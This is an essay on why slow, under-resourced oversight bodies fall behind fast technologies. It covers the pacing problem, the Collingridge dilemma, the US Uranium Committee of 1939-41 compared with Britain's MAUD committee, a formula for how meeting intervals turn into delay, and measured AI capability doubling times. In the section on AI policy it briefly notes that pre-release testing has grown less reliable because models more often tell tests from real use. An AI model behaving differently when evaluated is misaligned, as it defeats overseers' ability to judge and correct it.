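# Why slow, under-resourced oversight bodies fall behind dangerous technologies

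## Advisory and supervisory bodies, and what falling behind means

An oversight body is a committee, office or agency through which a government watches over an activity that could do serious harm. Governments have set up such bodies for nuclear fission, research on dangerous microbes, medicines, chemical plants, banks and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They range from a dozen experts who meet a few times a year and write to a minister to agencies that employ thousands of people and can shut a plant down. Critics of the weaker bodies, and sometimes of the stronger ones, complain that they work more slowly than the technology changes, so their findings are already out of date.

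### Kinds of body

An *advisory body* gives findings or recommendations but cannot order anyone to act. One example is the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys the science under a mandate from a 2023 international summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, who gave technical feedback on the draft. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and his writers decided what went into it. The US Uranium Committee of 1939, which looked into nuclear fission for President Roosevelt, was also advisory.

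A *supervisory body* has legal power to inspect, approve, forbid or penalise. For example, nobody may run a commercial power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In practice, an advisory panel whose advice ministers nearly always follow may change more than a supervisory body that rarely uses its powers.

A body's *secretariat* is the permanent staff who prepare its work between meetings. Bengio and colleagues list fourteen people in their secretariat, nine from the British government's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Members of expert panels usually have other jobs, so the work between meetings depends largely on these staff.

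A *mobilised programme* is a government effort with a large budget, full-time leadership, a deadline and priority at the top of government. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was not an oversight body, but it shows how fast a government can move once its leaders decide that speed matters.

### The four steps from hazard to action

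In every oversight body's work, somebody must notice a hazard, analyse it and reach a decision, and then somebody must act on that decision. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, David Rejeski lists almost the same sequence (issue identification, analysis, recommendations, implementation) and calls it "interminably long".

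An oversight body may first notice a danger through a scientific paper, an accident or a company's own disclosure. It then analyzes how likely and how severe the harm is, and what would reduce it. Finally, a supervisory body issues a rule, an order or a refusal, while an advisory body agrees on a recommendation. The advisory body no longer controls what happens after that. The official who receives its advice has to go through a similar but smaller process of reading it, weighing it against other business, deciding, and finding the money or legal authority to act.

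*Oversight delay* is the time from the appearance of a hazard to the first action that reduces it. The hazard may appear long before anybody notices it, and that time counts as part of the delay. A report, a public warning or the founding of a new committee does not end the delay, because none of them reduces the hazard by itself.

The starting date of a delay is often hard to fix. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dated the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and a comparable warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. Some people see earlier clues about CFCs, the report added. The second volume (2013) dated the identification of asbestosis, a lung disease, to between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer from asbestos to 1955, and mesothelioma, another cancer, to 1960. Estimates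 of the delay can therefore differ by decades depending on which harm the historian has in mind, and they mean little without a stated starting point.

A body *falls behind* when the hazard changes materially before the chain is complete. A change is material if knowing about it would have altered the analysis or the decision, for example because the hazard has spread to many more people, become more severe, or now arises in a way that the planned measure does not address. Whether a body falls behind therefore depends on how fast the hazard changes as well as how long the chain takes. For a measurable capability, the natural measure of speed is its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double. If a capability doubles every four months, it will reach eight times its starting level by the end of a chain that takes a year.

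Two arrangements affect how much a delay matters. The *default rule* determines whether an activity may go ahead before the body has decided. Under the American licensing rule, an unlicensed reactor stays shut while the regulator deliberates, whereas most consumer products can be sold until an authority intervenes. A *trigger* is a condition fixed in advance that starts a review or a restriction without a new decision, so part of the deciding is done before the hazard appears.

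The weaker bodies are slow for five reasons: they meet infrequently, lack money and staff, have low *standing*, have poor access to information, and give advice that nobody has to act on. A body's standing is how close it is to those who decide, and how hard it is to ignore, leave vacant or abolish.

### The pacing problem

Some of the difficulty would remain even if a government fixed all five. Scholars of law and technology use the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. The term is the subtitle of a book by Marchant and colleagues, which grew out of a project at Arizona State University.

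Gary Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is speeding up while legal institutions are "if anything, slowing down". As evidence that technology is accelerating, Marchant cites steady exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, similar gains in reading and synthesising DNA and in the resolution of brain scans, and the growth of internet connections and nanotechnology patents. On the legal side, he describes gridlocked legislatures, regulatory agencies that find it ever harder to change their own rules, and slow courts. As a result, he argues, outdated rules still govern some problems, while others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

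One of his examples is the regulation of ozone in city air. The US Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up polluted areas to a particular ozone standard. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically, but did not say what would happen to the requirements when it did. After a revision, it would be absurd to enforce them as written. Congress had written the requirements as if knowledge about ozone were fixed, and it could have foreseen the problem without predicting any new invention, because it had ordered the revisions itself.

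Marchant's growth curves measure technical performance and activity, and a chip with twice the computing power is not twice as dangerous. The curves do support the weaker claim that the facts on which a rule rests go out of date sooner than they used to. In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland considers whether the law could ignore a technology in the laboratory, apart from such matters as the consent of research subjects, and take it up when a product nears the market. He gives two reasons against waiting. Officials who follow a technology from early on learn it more easily than those who first meet it fully formed. Technologies also become "locked in", tied to so many other systems that changing course is difficult or impossible, even when a better path was plainly available at the start.

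### The Collingridge dilemma

Askland's second reason has a longer history. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. He saw that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Later, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

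Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car and its use, but they could not have predicted air pollution, the effects of leaded petrol or the changes to social life. Today the effects are obvious, but changing them means changing roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs. He called the early situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the late one the "control horn". Control becomes harder over time because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one requires altering many more. Large investments also make control harder. The European Environment Agency observes that where a technology needs huge initial investment, as power stations and chemical plants do, investors recover their outlay before anyone seriously reduces the risk.

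Collingridge thought control was still possible, though not through better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to prefer *corrigible* choices, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little expense. This means keeping several technical options open, building many small units instead of a few giant ones, and preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

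Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, criticizes these remedies on the grounds that corrigibility costs money and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so Collingridge's advice is hardest to apply in the very period he intended it for. Croy, however, denies that ignorance is ever so complete. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the motor car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

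Experience since 1980 has on the whole been better than the dilemma in its starkest form would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to limit. Governments did catch up with pollution from cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads. The article also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because engineers could build several layers of protection into a limited number of sites or highly standardised machines, though it acknowledges that its verdict on nuclear safety is contested. It counts lagging and then catching up as success only where nature can tolerate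 the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm was itself new, where the risk depended on how people and politics responded to an invention, and where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability.

An oversight body that works quickly has some choice between acting on thin evidence, while the technology is still easy to change, and waiting for more. A long delay mostly removes that choice, because the technology has probably become hard to change by the time the body's advice reaches anyone.

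### AI progress and policy cycles

General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task, is a good example of a broad and loosely defined capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This more than threefold increase implies a doubling time of less than eight months.

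They also give an example of a rule that such change can undermine. Some governments decide which AI models face extra duties by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers, so a threshold based only on training may miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

The comparison with legislation does not show how far behind a particular body must be, because passing a statute is about the slowest thing a government does, and an existing office can notice and analyse a hazard without one. The mismatch matters most at the last two steps of the chain, where a body lacks powers and has to wait for a legislature to grant them.

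Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that in his account time at least brings knowledge. With AI, evidence about new risks emerges slowly while the systems keep changing, and testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The European Environment Agency describes a related pattern in older industries. By the time researchers have confirmed a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume that the current version is safe. Waiting may therefore produce less knowledge than Collingridge supposed.

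### Restraining a technology and advancing one

Governments ask some bodies, such as drug regulators, to restrain a technology and others, such as the Uranium Committee, to advance it. The committee's task was to find out whether fission could be useful to the United States. Slowness can harm both kinds of work, but in different ways.

When a body that should advance a technology is slow, its benefits arrive late or a rival gets there first. The effect of delay by a body that should restrain a technology depends on whether the activity may continue while the body decides. If it may, the harm spreads and the technology becomes entrenched. If the activity must wait for a decision, the result is much like delay by a body that should advance the technology, because people wait for something that could have helped them, as patients do during a long drug review.

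The European Environment Agency argues that these losses are unequal. If an early warning leads to restrictions and further research shows it was a false alarm, the government lifts the restrictions and society has lost some years of benefit. If nobody acts and the warning proves right much later, some of the damage, such as persistent contamination or the loss of a species, may be permanent. The agency adds that false alarms seem rare, since a review of 88 alleged cases confirmed only four. That figure deserves less weight than the argument. It shows that critics often mislabel warnings as false alarms, but it does not give the share of all early warnings that turn out wrong, and the agency drew its main case studies largely from hazards already known to have done harm. However, delaying a technology can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

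The difference also limits what an oversight body can learn from a mobilised programme. Croy notes that giving up flexibility for speed can be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS. People running such a programme know their goal and can usually tell when they have reached it. A restraining body has to find the hazard first, often in somebody else's laboratory, and if it gives up flexibility it may lock in a rule that turns out to be wrong. The Manhattan Project can show how money, staff and rank speed up analysis and decisions, but it is a much weaker guide to noticing a danger that nobody has yet defined.

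## The United States Uranium Committee, 1939 to 1941

Before the Manhattan Project, the American government asked a small group, the Advisory Committee on Uranium, to advise it on nuclear fission. In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which can power a ship or, if it is fast enough, cause an explosion. Physicists announced the discovery of fission in January 1939, and the committee first met nine months later. The main early account of its work is Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), usually called the Smyth Report. Smyth, a physicist, joined the committee in the summer of 1941, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues.

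### The first year

Scientists approached the armed forces first. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its officials, who expressed interest but did nothing more. In August Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, could not present the letter until 11 October.

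Within days, Roosevelt appointed a committee made up of Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, he turned to government scientists because the work had to stay secret and because the administration and the wider scientific community had little confidence in each other. The committee met on 21 October 1939 with Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, three physicists who had emigrated from Hungary. According to the same history, they were among the most knowledgeable nuclear physicists in the country.

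On 1 November, eleven days after the meeting, the committee reported to Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was a possibility and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. Graphite, a form of carbon, slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. But carbon also absorbs some neutrons, and if it absorbs too many, the chain reaction stops. The physicists wanted the graphite so they could measure this absorption.

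After this quick start the committee slowed down. A memorandum of 20 February 1940 records the first funding, $6,000 from the Army and Navy. Smyth dates the committee's next meeting to 28 April, 190 days after the first, while the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* gives 27 April. The two accounts agree on the first meeting, the November report and the $6,000. The department's account draws on Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Richard Hewlett had access to classified files when he wrote it, but the commission's officials could alter the text. Smyth also describes the committee's meetings as very informal, so its members may have done some business between the first two.

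During those 190 days, news arrived that researchers at Columbia and Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up just 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238. A report also arrived that the Germans had turned over much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium work. People at the April meeting generally felt that the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendations. The committee preferred to wait for the carbon measurements from Columbia, which were due soon.

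Taken alone, that decision was reasonable. The results came by the middle of May and showed that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought, so graphite would probably work. But the committee had recommended on 1 November that graphite be bought for this measurement, and the services had taken up to 111 days to provide the first $6,000. If they had paid in November, the committee would probably have had the results in April.

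On 15 June 1940 Briggs called together a larger group of physicists, who recommended spending about $40,000 on further measurements and about $100,000 on uranium and graphite for a trial with a fifth to a quarter of the material a chain reaction would need. The government signed the resulting contract with Columbia, for $40,000, on 8 November. Until then, the physicists had spent very little public money, including about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium.

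### Briggs's other job and the move to the NDRC

Throughout this period Briggs also ran the Bureau of Standards, the government's laboratory for testing and measurement. *World War II Research (1941-45)*, a history by the Bureau's successor, NIST, describes its other work. In September 1939 Briggs offered to raise the Bureau's output of optical glass from 9,000 to 75,000 pounds a year and to test strategic materials for the government. The Bureau was also midway through a five-year survey of truck scales in all 48 states. Uranium was the first of more than twenty projects it took on for the government's new wartime research organisation, and by December 1941 war research occupied 90 per cent of its staff.

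Briggs cannot have worked on uranium full-time, though this evidence doesn't show how many hours he gave it. His post also helped the project in some ways. The Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* mentions that Philip Abelson of the Carnegie Institution developed one uranium-235 separation method at the Bureau because it had better facilities.

In June 1940, at the urging of the engineer Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) and placed the Uranium Committee under it, reporting to Bush. Bush kept Briggs as chairman, dropped the two officers and added academic and government physicists. According to the Department of Energy, the change gave the committee a place in the defence effort, freed it from depending only on the military for money, and gave uranium research a forceful advocate who could see the president. The first money after the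 change still came from the Army and Navy, according to Smyth.

As part of the move, Bush excluded foreign-born scientists from membership in deference to the Army and Navy, although they had supplied most of the committee's early expertise. Gregory Breit, a member, still often consulted two of them, Wigner and Teller, with Briggs's permission. In the summer of 1941 Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, enlarged the committee again and gave it subsections for isotope separation, power production, heavy water and theory.

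### The outside reviews of 1941

By early 1941 some physicists had lost patience, and Ernest Lawrence, director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, pressed for a faster programme. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) recounts that the physicist Karl Compton forwarded Lawrence's views to Bush and warned him that Briggs and the committee were moving too slowly. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs. The committee could evidently move faster when pushed, because money soon followed for Lawrence's work on plutonium, a newly discovered element that might also fuel a bomb, and for a device at Minnesota that separated uranium isotopes.

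Smyth writes that Briggs asked Bush in the spring of 1941 to arrange an impartial review, and that Bush passed the request to the National Academy of Sciences. Gosling describes the review as Bush's response to Lawrence's complaints. Both accounts may be right, since Bush could have had the complaints and the request at the same time. Briggs's request suggests that he was not trying to protect a slow committee from outside judgment.

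Arthur Compton of the University of Chicago led the review. His *Report of the Uranium Committee* (May 1941) recommended a much stronger effort over the next six months and noted that Briggs had urged the same on his committee's behalf. Compton congratulated the committee on its "excellent progress", but he also proposed a small research subcommittee to plan the experiments and confer continuously, and insisted that the project's scientists hear of one another's results. These proposals suggest that, despite his praise, the committee was not coordinating the work well enough. He doubted that the country could spend much less than $2 million on achieving a chain reaction without falling behind others, and he did not expect a bomb before 1945.

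The NDRC approved $267,000 in July, but Bush still lacked the evidence he wanted that uranium would matter in the coming war. He had requested a second report, on the engineering, but the one delivered on 11 July offered no immediate applications. A third, on 6 November, concluded that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million.

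By then the reorganisation that ended the committee's control was already taking shape. Members heard about it just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Bush took the programme under his own supervision and put Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey in charge of its research. The old committee continued to exist in name until the summer of 1942.

The dates in Smyth and Gosling make it possible to compare how long money took to follow each request or report.

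| Request or report | Money that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| First committee report, 1 November 1939 | $6,000 from the Army and Navy, by 20 February 1940 | up to 111 |
| Physicists' request for about $140,000, 15 June 1940 | $40,000 contract with Columbia, 8 November 1940 | 146 |
| First Academy report, 17 May 1941 | $267,000 from the NDRC, 18 July 1941 | 62 |
| Third Academy report, 6 November 1941 | $400,000 for Lawrence's work, 18 December 1941 | 42 |

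The later sums in the table were larger and came sooner. The steps are not strictly comparable, because the first two end in a transfer and a signed contract, while the third is only an approval. War had also broken out before the last one. Even so, careful review is unlikely to explain the early waits, since officials later examined far larger requests in less time. The wait in 1940 was probably longer because the NDRC was being set up at the time.

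By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total. By then the NDRC had approved several million dollars for radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory.

### Twenty-six months or three years

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the United States was stuck for three years, half the war, in a "badly run, resource-poor committee". Smyth's dates do not support that figure, since the first meeting in October 1939 and the reorganisation of December 1941 were about 26 months apart, a little over a third of the war. Counting to the summer of 1942, when the committee formally disbanded, comes closer to three years, but Bush had been running the programme for months by then.

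Ord also compares the $15 million spent in the first three years with the $1.8 billion spent in the last three. The $15 million is about fifty times the value of the projects approved by November 1941, so most of it was probably spent after the committee had lost control. The committee therefore had even less money than Ord's comparison implies, though for a shorter time.

It is fair to call the Uranium Committee resource-poor, but harder to judge whether it was badly run. Briggs had no money of his own to give out in the first year, and Compton's reviewers, who met his committee in April 1941, praised its work.

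### Britain's MAUD Committee

Britain is a useful comparison because it also gave the problem to a committee of scientists. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode through fission by fast neutrons and might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. They set this out in a short memorandum. The government responded by setting up a committee, later code-named MAUD, under the physicist George Thomson to find out whether they were right.

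Most of its members were university physicists who did the research themselves or directed it. They divided the problem among several universities and pooled the results. Compton's report mentions one piece of this work, an encouraging experiment with 120 kilograms of heavy water by Hans von Halban in Cambridge. The British reviewed the whole subject between April and July 1941, and their official report is dated 15 July.

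According to Gosling, the MAUD report estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. It recommended separating the uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. Andrew Brown recounts that by September, Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the advice to give the work the highest priority.

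MAUD took well over a year, but it had the advantage of a definite question from the start. Roosevelt had asked Briggs's committee to look into uranium in general, and its money went mainly towards a chain reaction with slow neutrons, which was a more obvious route to power than to a bomb. The British were also at war, and Brown attributes the urgency of their project to the threat of a German bomb. These differences make it hard to tell how much the committee's composition mattered, but they do show that a part-time committee of scientists could have reached the right conclusion.

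The British MAUD report was more useful to Bush than Compton's work because it described a specific weapon and a way to make it, but it was not simply the better forecast. It dismissed plutonium, which fueled one of the two bombs the United States dropped on Japan, and its two-year estimate was about half the time actually needed. Compton's cautious date of 1945 turned out to be right, though he reached it by reasoning about the wrong kind of bomb.

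### Whether Briggs buried the British report

In a well-known story, Briggs was to blame for the slow American response. As Ord tells it, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to learn why nobody had answered the MAUD report, and found that Briggs had filed it away without showing it to the scientists. In some versions, Briggs kept it locked up. Oliphant then told Lawrence about the British results, and they argued in Washington for a larger effort.

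Briggs may well have kept his copy of the British report from his scientists, but Smyth's account makes this much less important, because Briggs's superiors got the report by another route. Smyth writes that Bush and Conant informally saw accounts of British opinion during the summer of 1941, including the first draft of the report. Gosling dates the arrival of a draft to within days of the disappointing Academy report of 11 July and says it came through the NDRC's liaison office in London. The official version reached Conant on 3 October, and Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October.

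Even if Briggs had been the only channel, the story could explain only a small part of the 26-month delay, because Bush met with Roosevelt 86 days after the date of the official report. Some of the hesitation in those weeks also came from above Briggs, since Brown describes Bush and Conant's first reaction to the British report as ambivalent.

Oliphant's visit probably helped. Smyth mentions it only briefly, as the start of one of many informal discussions, but he was a former member of the committee and had reason to be kind to its chairman. Lawrence, Conant and Arthur Compton talked in Chicago that September and agreed that the programme should be pushed, and several people told Bush the same. By then, new measurements on uranium-235 also supported this.

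The sources also disagree about whether Compton's reviewers saw the British report. *The British Mission*, an account of British participation in the bomb project, says they received copies. Smyth says they did not, and considers this an advantage because it kept the American and British conclusions independent. If Smyth is right, withholding the report left the reviewers with less information but gave Bush a better check on it.

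### Missing physics or a weak committee

A rival explanation for the delay is that the Americans did not know the physics needed for a practical bomb. Such a bomb needs fission by fast neutrons, because with slow neutrons the uranium heats up and flies apart before much of it has split, and the explosion is weak. Ord writes that the American programme went two years without noticing this problem or considering a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235, until the British explained both.

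Gosling disagrees with part of this. He writes that physicists already knew in 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons. They did not know whether fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction in uranium-235, and they had no enriched samples to test it. Some American physicists may have understood the need for fast neutrons by May 1941, but Compton's report of that month, on which Bush was supposed to base his decision, discusses a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons.

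The reviewers' failure to consider a fast-neutron bomb is good evidence for the physics explanation. They came from outside the committee, included some of the country's best physicists and finished their first report within weeks, but they still missed the idea. A more active Uranium Committee might have given Bush the same inconclusive answer earlier. According to Ord, the German programme apparently missed the idea too, so it was easy to overlook. The funding for radar also supports the physics explanation. Bush and the NDRC were willing to spend millions on radar in peacetime because they expected it to matter in the war, and until mid-1941 they had little reason to expect that of uranium. Even Fermi had thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely.

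But Frisch and Peierls had no enriched uranium either. They made their estimate on paper, at almost no cost. Somebody in the United States could have done the same in 1940 if the committee had asked for it. Instead, as Smyth describes, nearly all the American work on chain reactions in June 1940 was at Columbia, where Fermi and Szilard were pursuing a slow-neutron chain reaction in graphite. Part of the physics was therefore missing because of what the committee chose to study. We cannot know whether a different committee would have chosen better.

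The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the delay. In the first year, the physicists and the committee agreed on cheap experiments but waited months for small sums that could have been granted without any new physics. This seems to have happened because the committee had no funds and little claim on those who had them. Before the summer of 1941, however, nobody had shown Bush that a bomb could be ready in time, and without that argument even a well-funded committee would probably not have obtained the $50–100 million that Compton's reviewers later estimated for separating uranium-235. The actual cost was far higher. Ord puts it at about 60 per cent of the whole Manhattan Project budget. According to the Academy's own history, Briggs's committee "had now gone as far as it could" by the spring of 1940, because the task called for more authority than it had.

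### A weapon project as evidence about oversight

The Uranium Committee was trying to help develop a technology, which limits what its history can show about bodies that try to restrain one. The physicists wanted to share their results with the government, and universities were glad to take government contracts. An oversight body often has to get information from companies that would rather keep it, and to impose burdens on people who object. The committee took months to get $6,000 to willing scientists, so a restraining body with equally weak arrangements might do worse, but this case does not demonstrate that.

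The same circle of physicists also ran a small committee to restrict publication on fission, and it worked well. In the spring of 1939, Szilard and others tried to get physicists to agree not to publish fission research. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals, and it was in place later that spring. Editors sent Breit the fission papers they were unsure about publishing, and he usually circulated them to a subcommittee and told the editors its decision. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful, although it was voluntary. Within about a year, according to the Academy's history, 237 journals were cooperating across all fields related to defence.

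Five of the six members of that subcommittee, including Briggs, also sat on the Uranium Committee after June 1940. The same people could evidently act quickly when they needed no money, could work by post and had editors who waited for their answer. These conditions were unusually favourable, and war work soon left few papers to review, so the failure of 1939 is probably the better guide to harder cases. A single refusal in Paris was enough to defeat an attempt at restraint that most of the leading physicists supported, whereas a government that decides to build a weapon needs nobody else's agreement.

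Hindsight also affects how harmful the committee's slowness seems. Critics of the delay feared that Germany would get a bomb first, which was reasonable given what they knew in 1941. Gosling notes that German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, so the disaster these critics feared was never close. Ord warns against using the bomb's development as a guide to later technologies. He points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that companies rather than governments may now lead the work, and that the process depends partly on chance, so the same effort might have turned out differently a second time.

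## How meeting intervals turn into delay

The Uranium Committee's first two meetings were 190 days apart. A committee that meets about every six months usually takes much longer than six months to act on a new hazard, because it has to wait for more than one meeting.

### Deriving the delay

Suppose a committee meets every T months, and its members must receive their papers L months before each meeting. Suppose also that the secretariat notices a hazard and writes it up on the day it appears. This assumption is optimistic, since noticing a hazard can take years.

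The paper has to wait for the next deadline. Deadlines, like meetings, are T months apart. If the hazard is equally likely to appear at any point between two deadlines, the wait ranges from zero to T months and averages T/2. The committee then discusses the paper L months after the deadline.

Members often want more evidence, or a draft recommendation, before they commit themselves. If they need k meetings to decide, the last one comes (k − 1)T months after the first. Whoever has to act on the decision then takes another *a* months. The mean delay D is the sum of these:

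D = L + T/2 + (k − 1)T + a

Suppose a committee requires papers one month before a meeting, takes two meetings to decide and then needs three months to act. If it meets every six months, the mean delay is 1 + 3 + 6 + 3 = 13 months, ranging from 10 months for a hazard that just makes the paper deadline to 16 for one that just misses it. If it meets monthly, the mean delay is 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 5.5 months. Permanent staff who need a month for analysis and have delegated power to act as soon as they finish would take one month.

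The formula also assumes that every scheduled meeting takes place and reaches the item. Suppose one in five doesn't, because too few members come or the agenda overruns. The committee then needs an average of 2.5 scheduled meetings to get two that reach the item. This raises the half-yearly committee's delay from 13 months to 16, but the monthly committee's only from 5.5 months to 6.

### Growth during the delay

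A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) over the mean delay D. The table gives this factor for doubling times of four and seven months, with L = 1 and a = 3 in every row but the last.

| Arrangement | Mean delay (months) | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly meetings, two needed | 13 | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Quarterly meetings, two needed | 8.5 | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |
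| Half-yearly meetings, one needed | 7 | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Monthly meetings, two needed | 5.5 | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Staff act after one month's analysis | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

These factors assume that a hazard appears midway between meetings. With half-yearly meetings and d = 4, the factor ranges from 5.7 to 16, depending on when the hazard appears. The average over all hazards is about 9.9, slightly above the figure in the table, because a longer wait raises the factor by more than an equally shorter wait lowers it.

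A committee that meets every six months would shorten delays more by deciding at the first meeting than by meeting quarterly and still needing two meetings. Deciding at the first meeting would take no extra time from members, though it may lower the quality of the decision.

Meeting more often brings diminishing returns. When two meetings are needed, the time before the decision is one month for papers plus 1.5T. This equals the three months needed to carry out the advice when T is about 40 days. If a committee meets more often than that, most of the delay comes after its decision. Weekly meetings would reduce the total delay to about 4.3 months, and even a committee in permanent session would take four months, a full doubling at d = 4. A monthly committee whose advice took one month to carry out, instead of three, would have a shorter delay than either, at 3.5 months. An advisory body has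 little control over how long its advice takes to carry out, so there is a limit to what it can gain by meeting more often.

### Choosing a doubling time

The most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving is the *time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures task difficulty. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

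The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days (6.5 months) since 2019, 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so switching to the new set shortened the estimate by a fifth. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and it estimated the human times for the rest.

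The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models that it tested soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, leaves open whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump. The paper also gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, calculated from METR's software results since late 2024.

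METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. Later that month, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth formula needs only the doubling time, which is the more reliable of the two numbers. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled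 people, which could still bias the doubling time, and the reanalysis could not test for this.

Four months is therefore a fair central value for the doubling time in recent years, and seven months is a cautious one, close to METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. The choice matters a great deal to a slow body, which has to forecast the speed of the technology. Over a 13-month delay, growth is about 22 times at METR's fastest rate and about 3 times at AISI's old estimate of eight months. For staff who act within a month, the same two rates give 1.3 and 1.1 times, so a wrong estimate matters much less.

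In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that all of these estimates are too fast for real work. He says that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messier work. According to him, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

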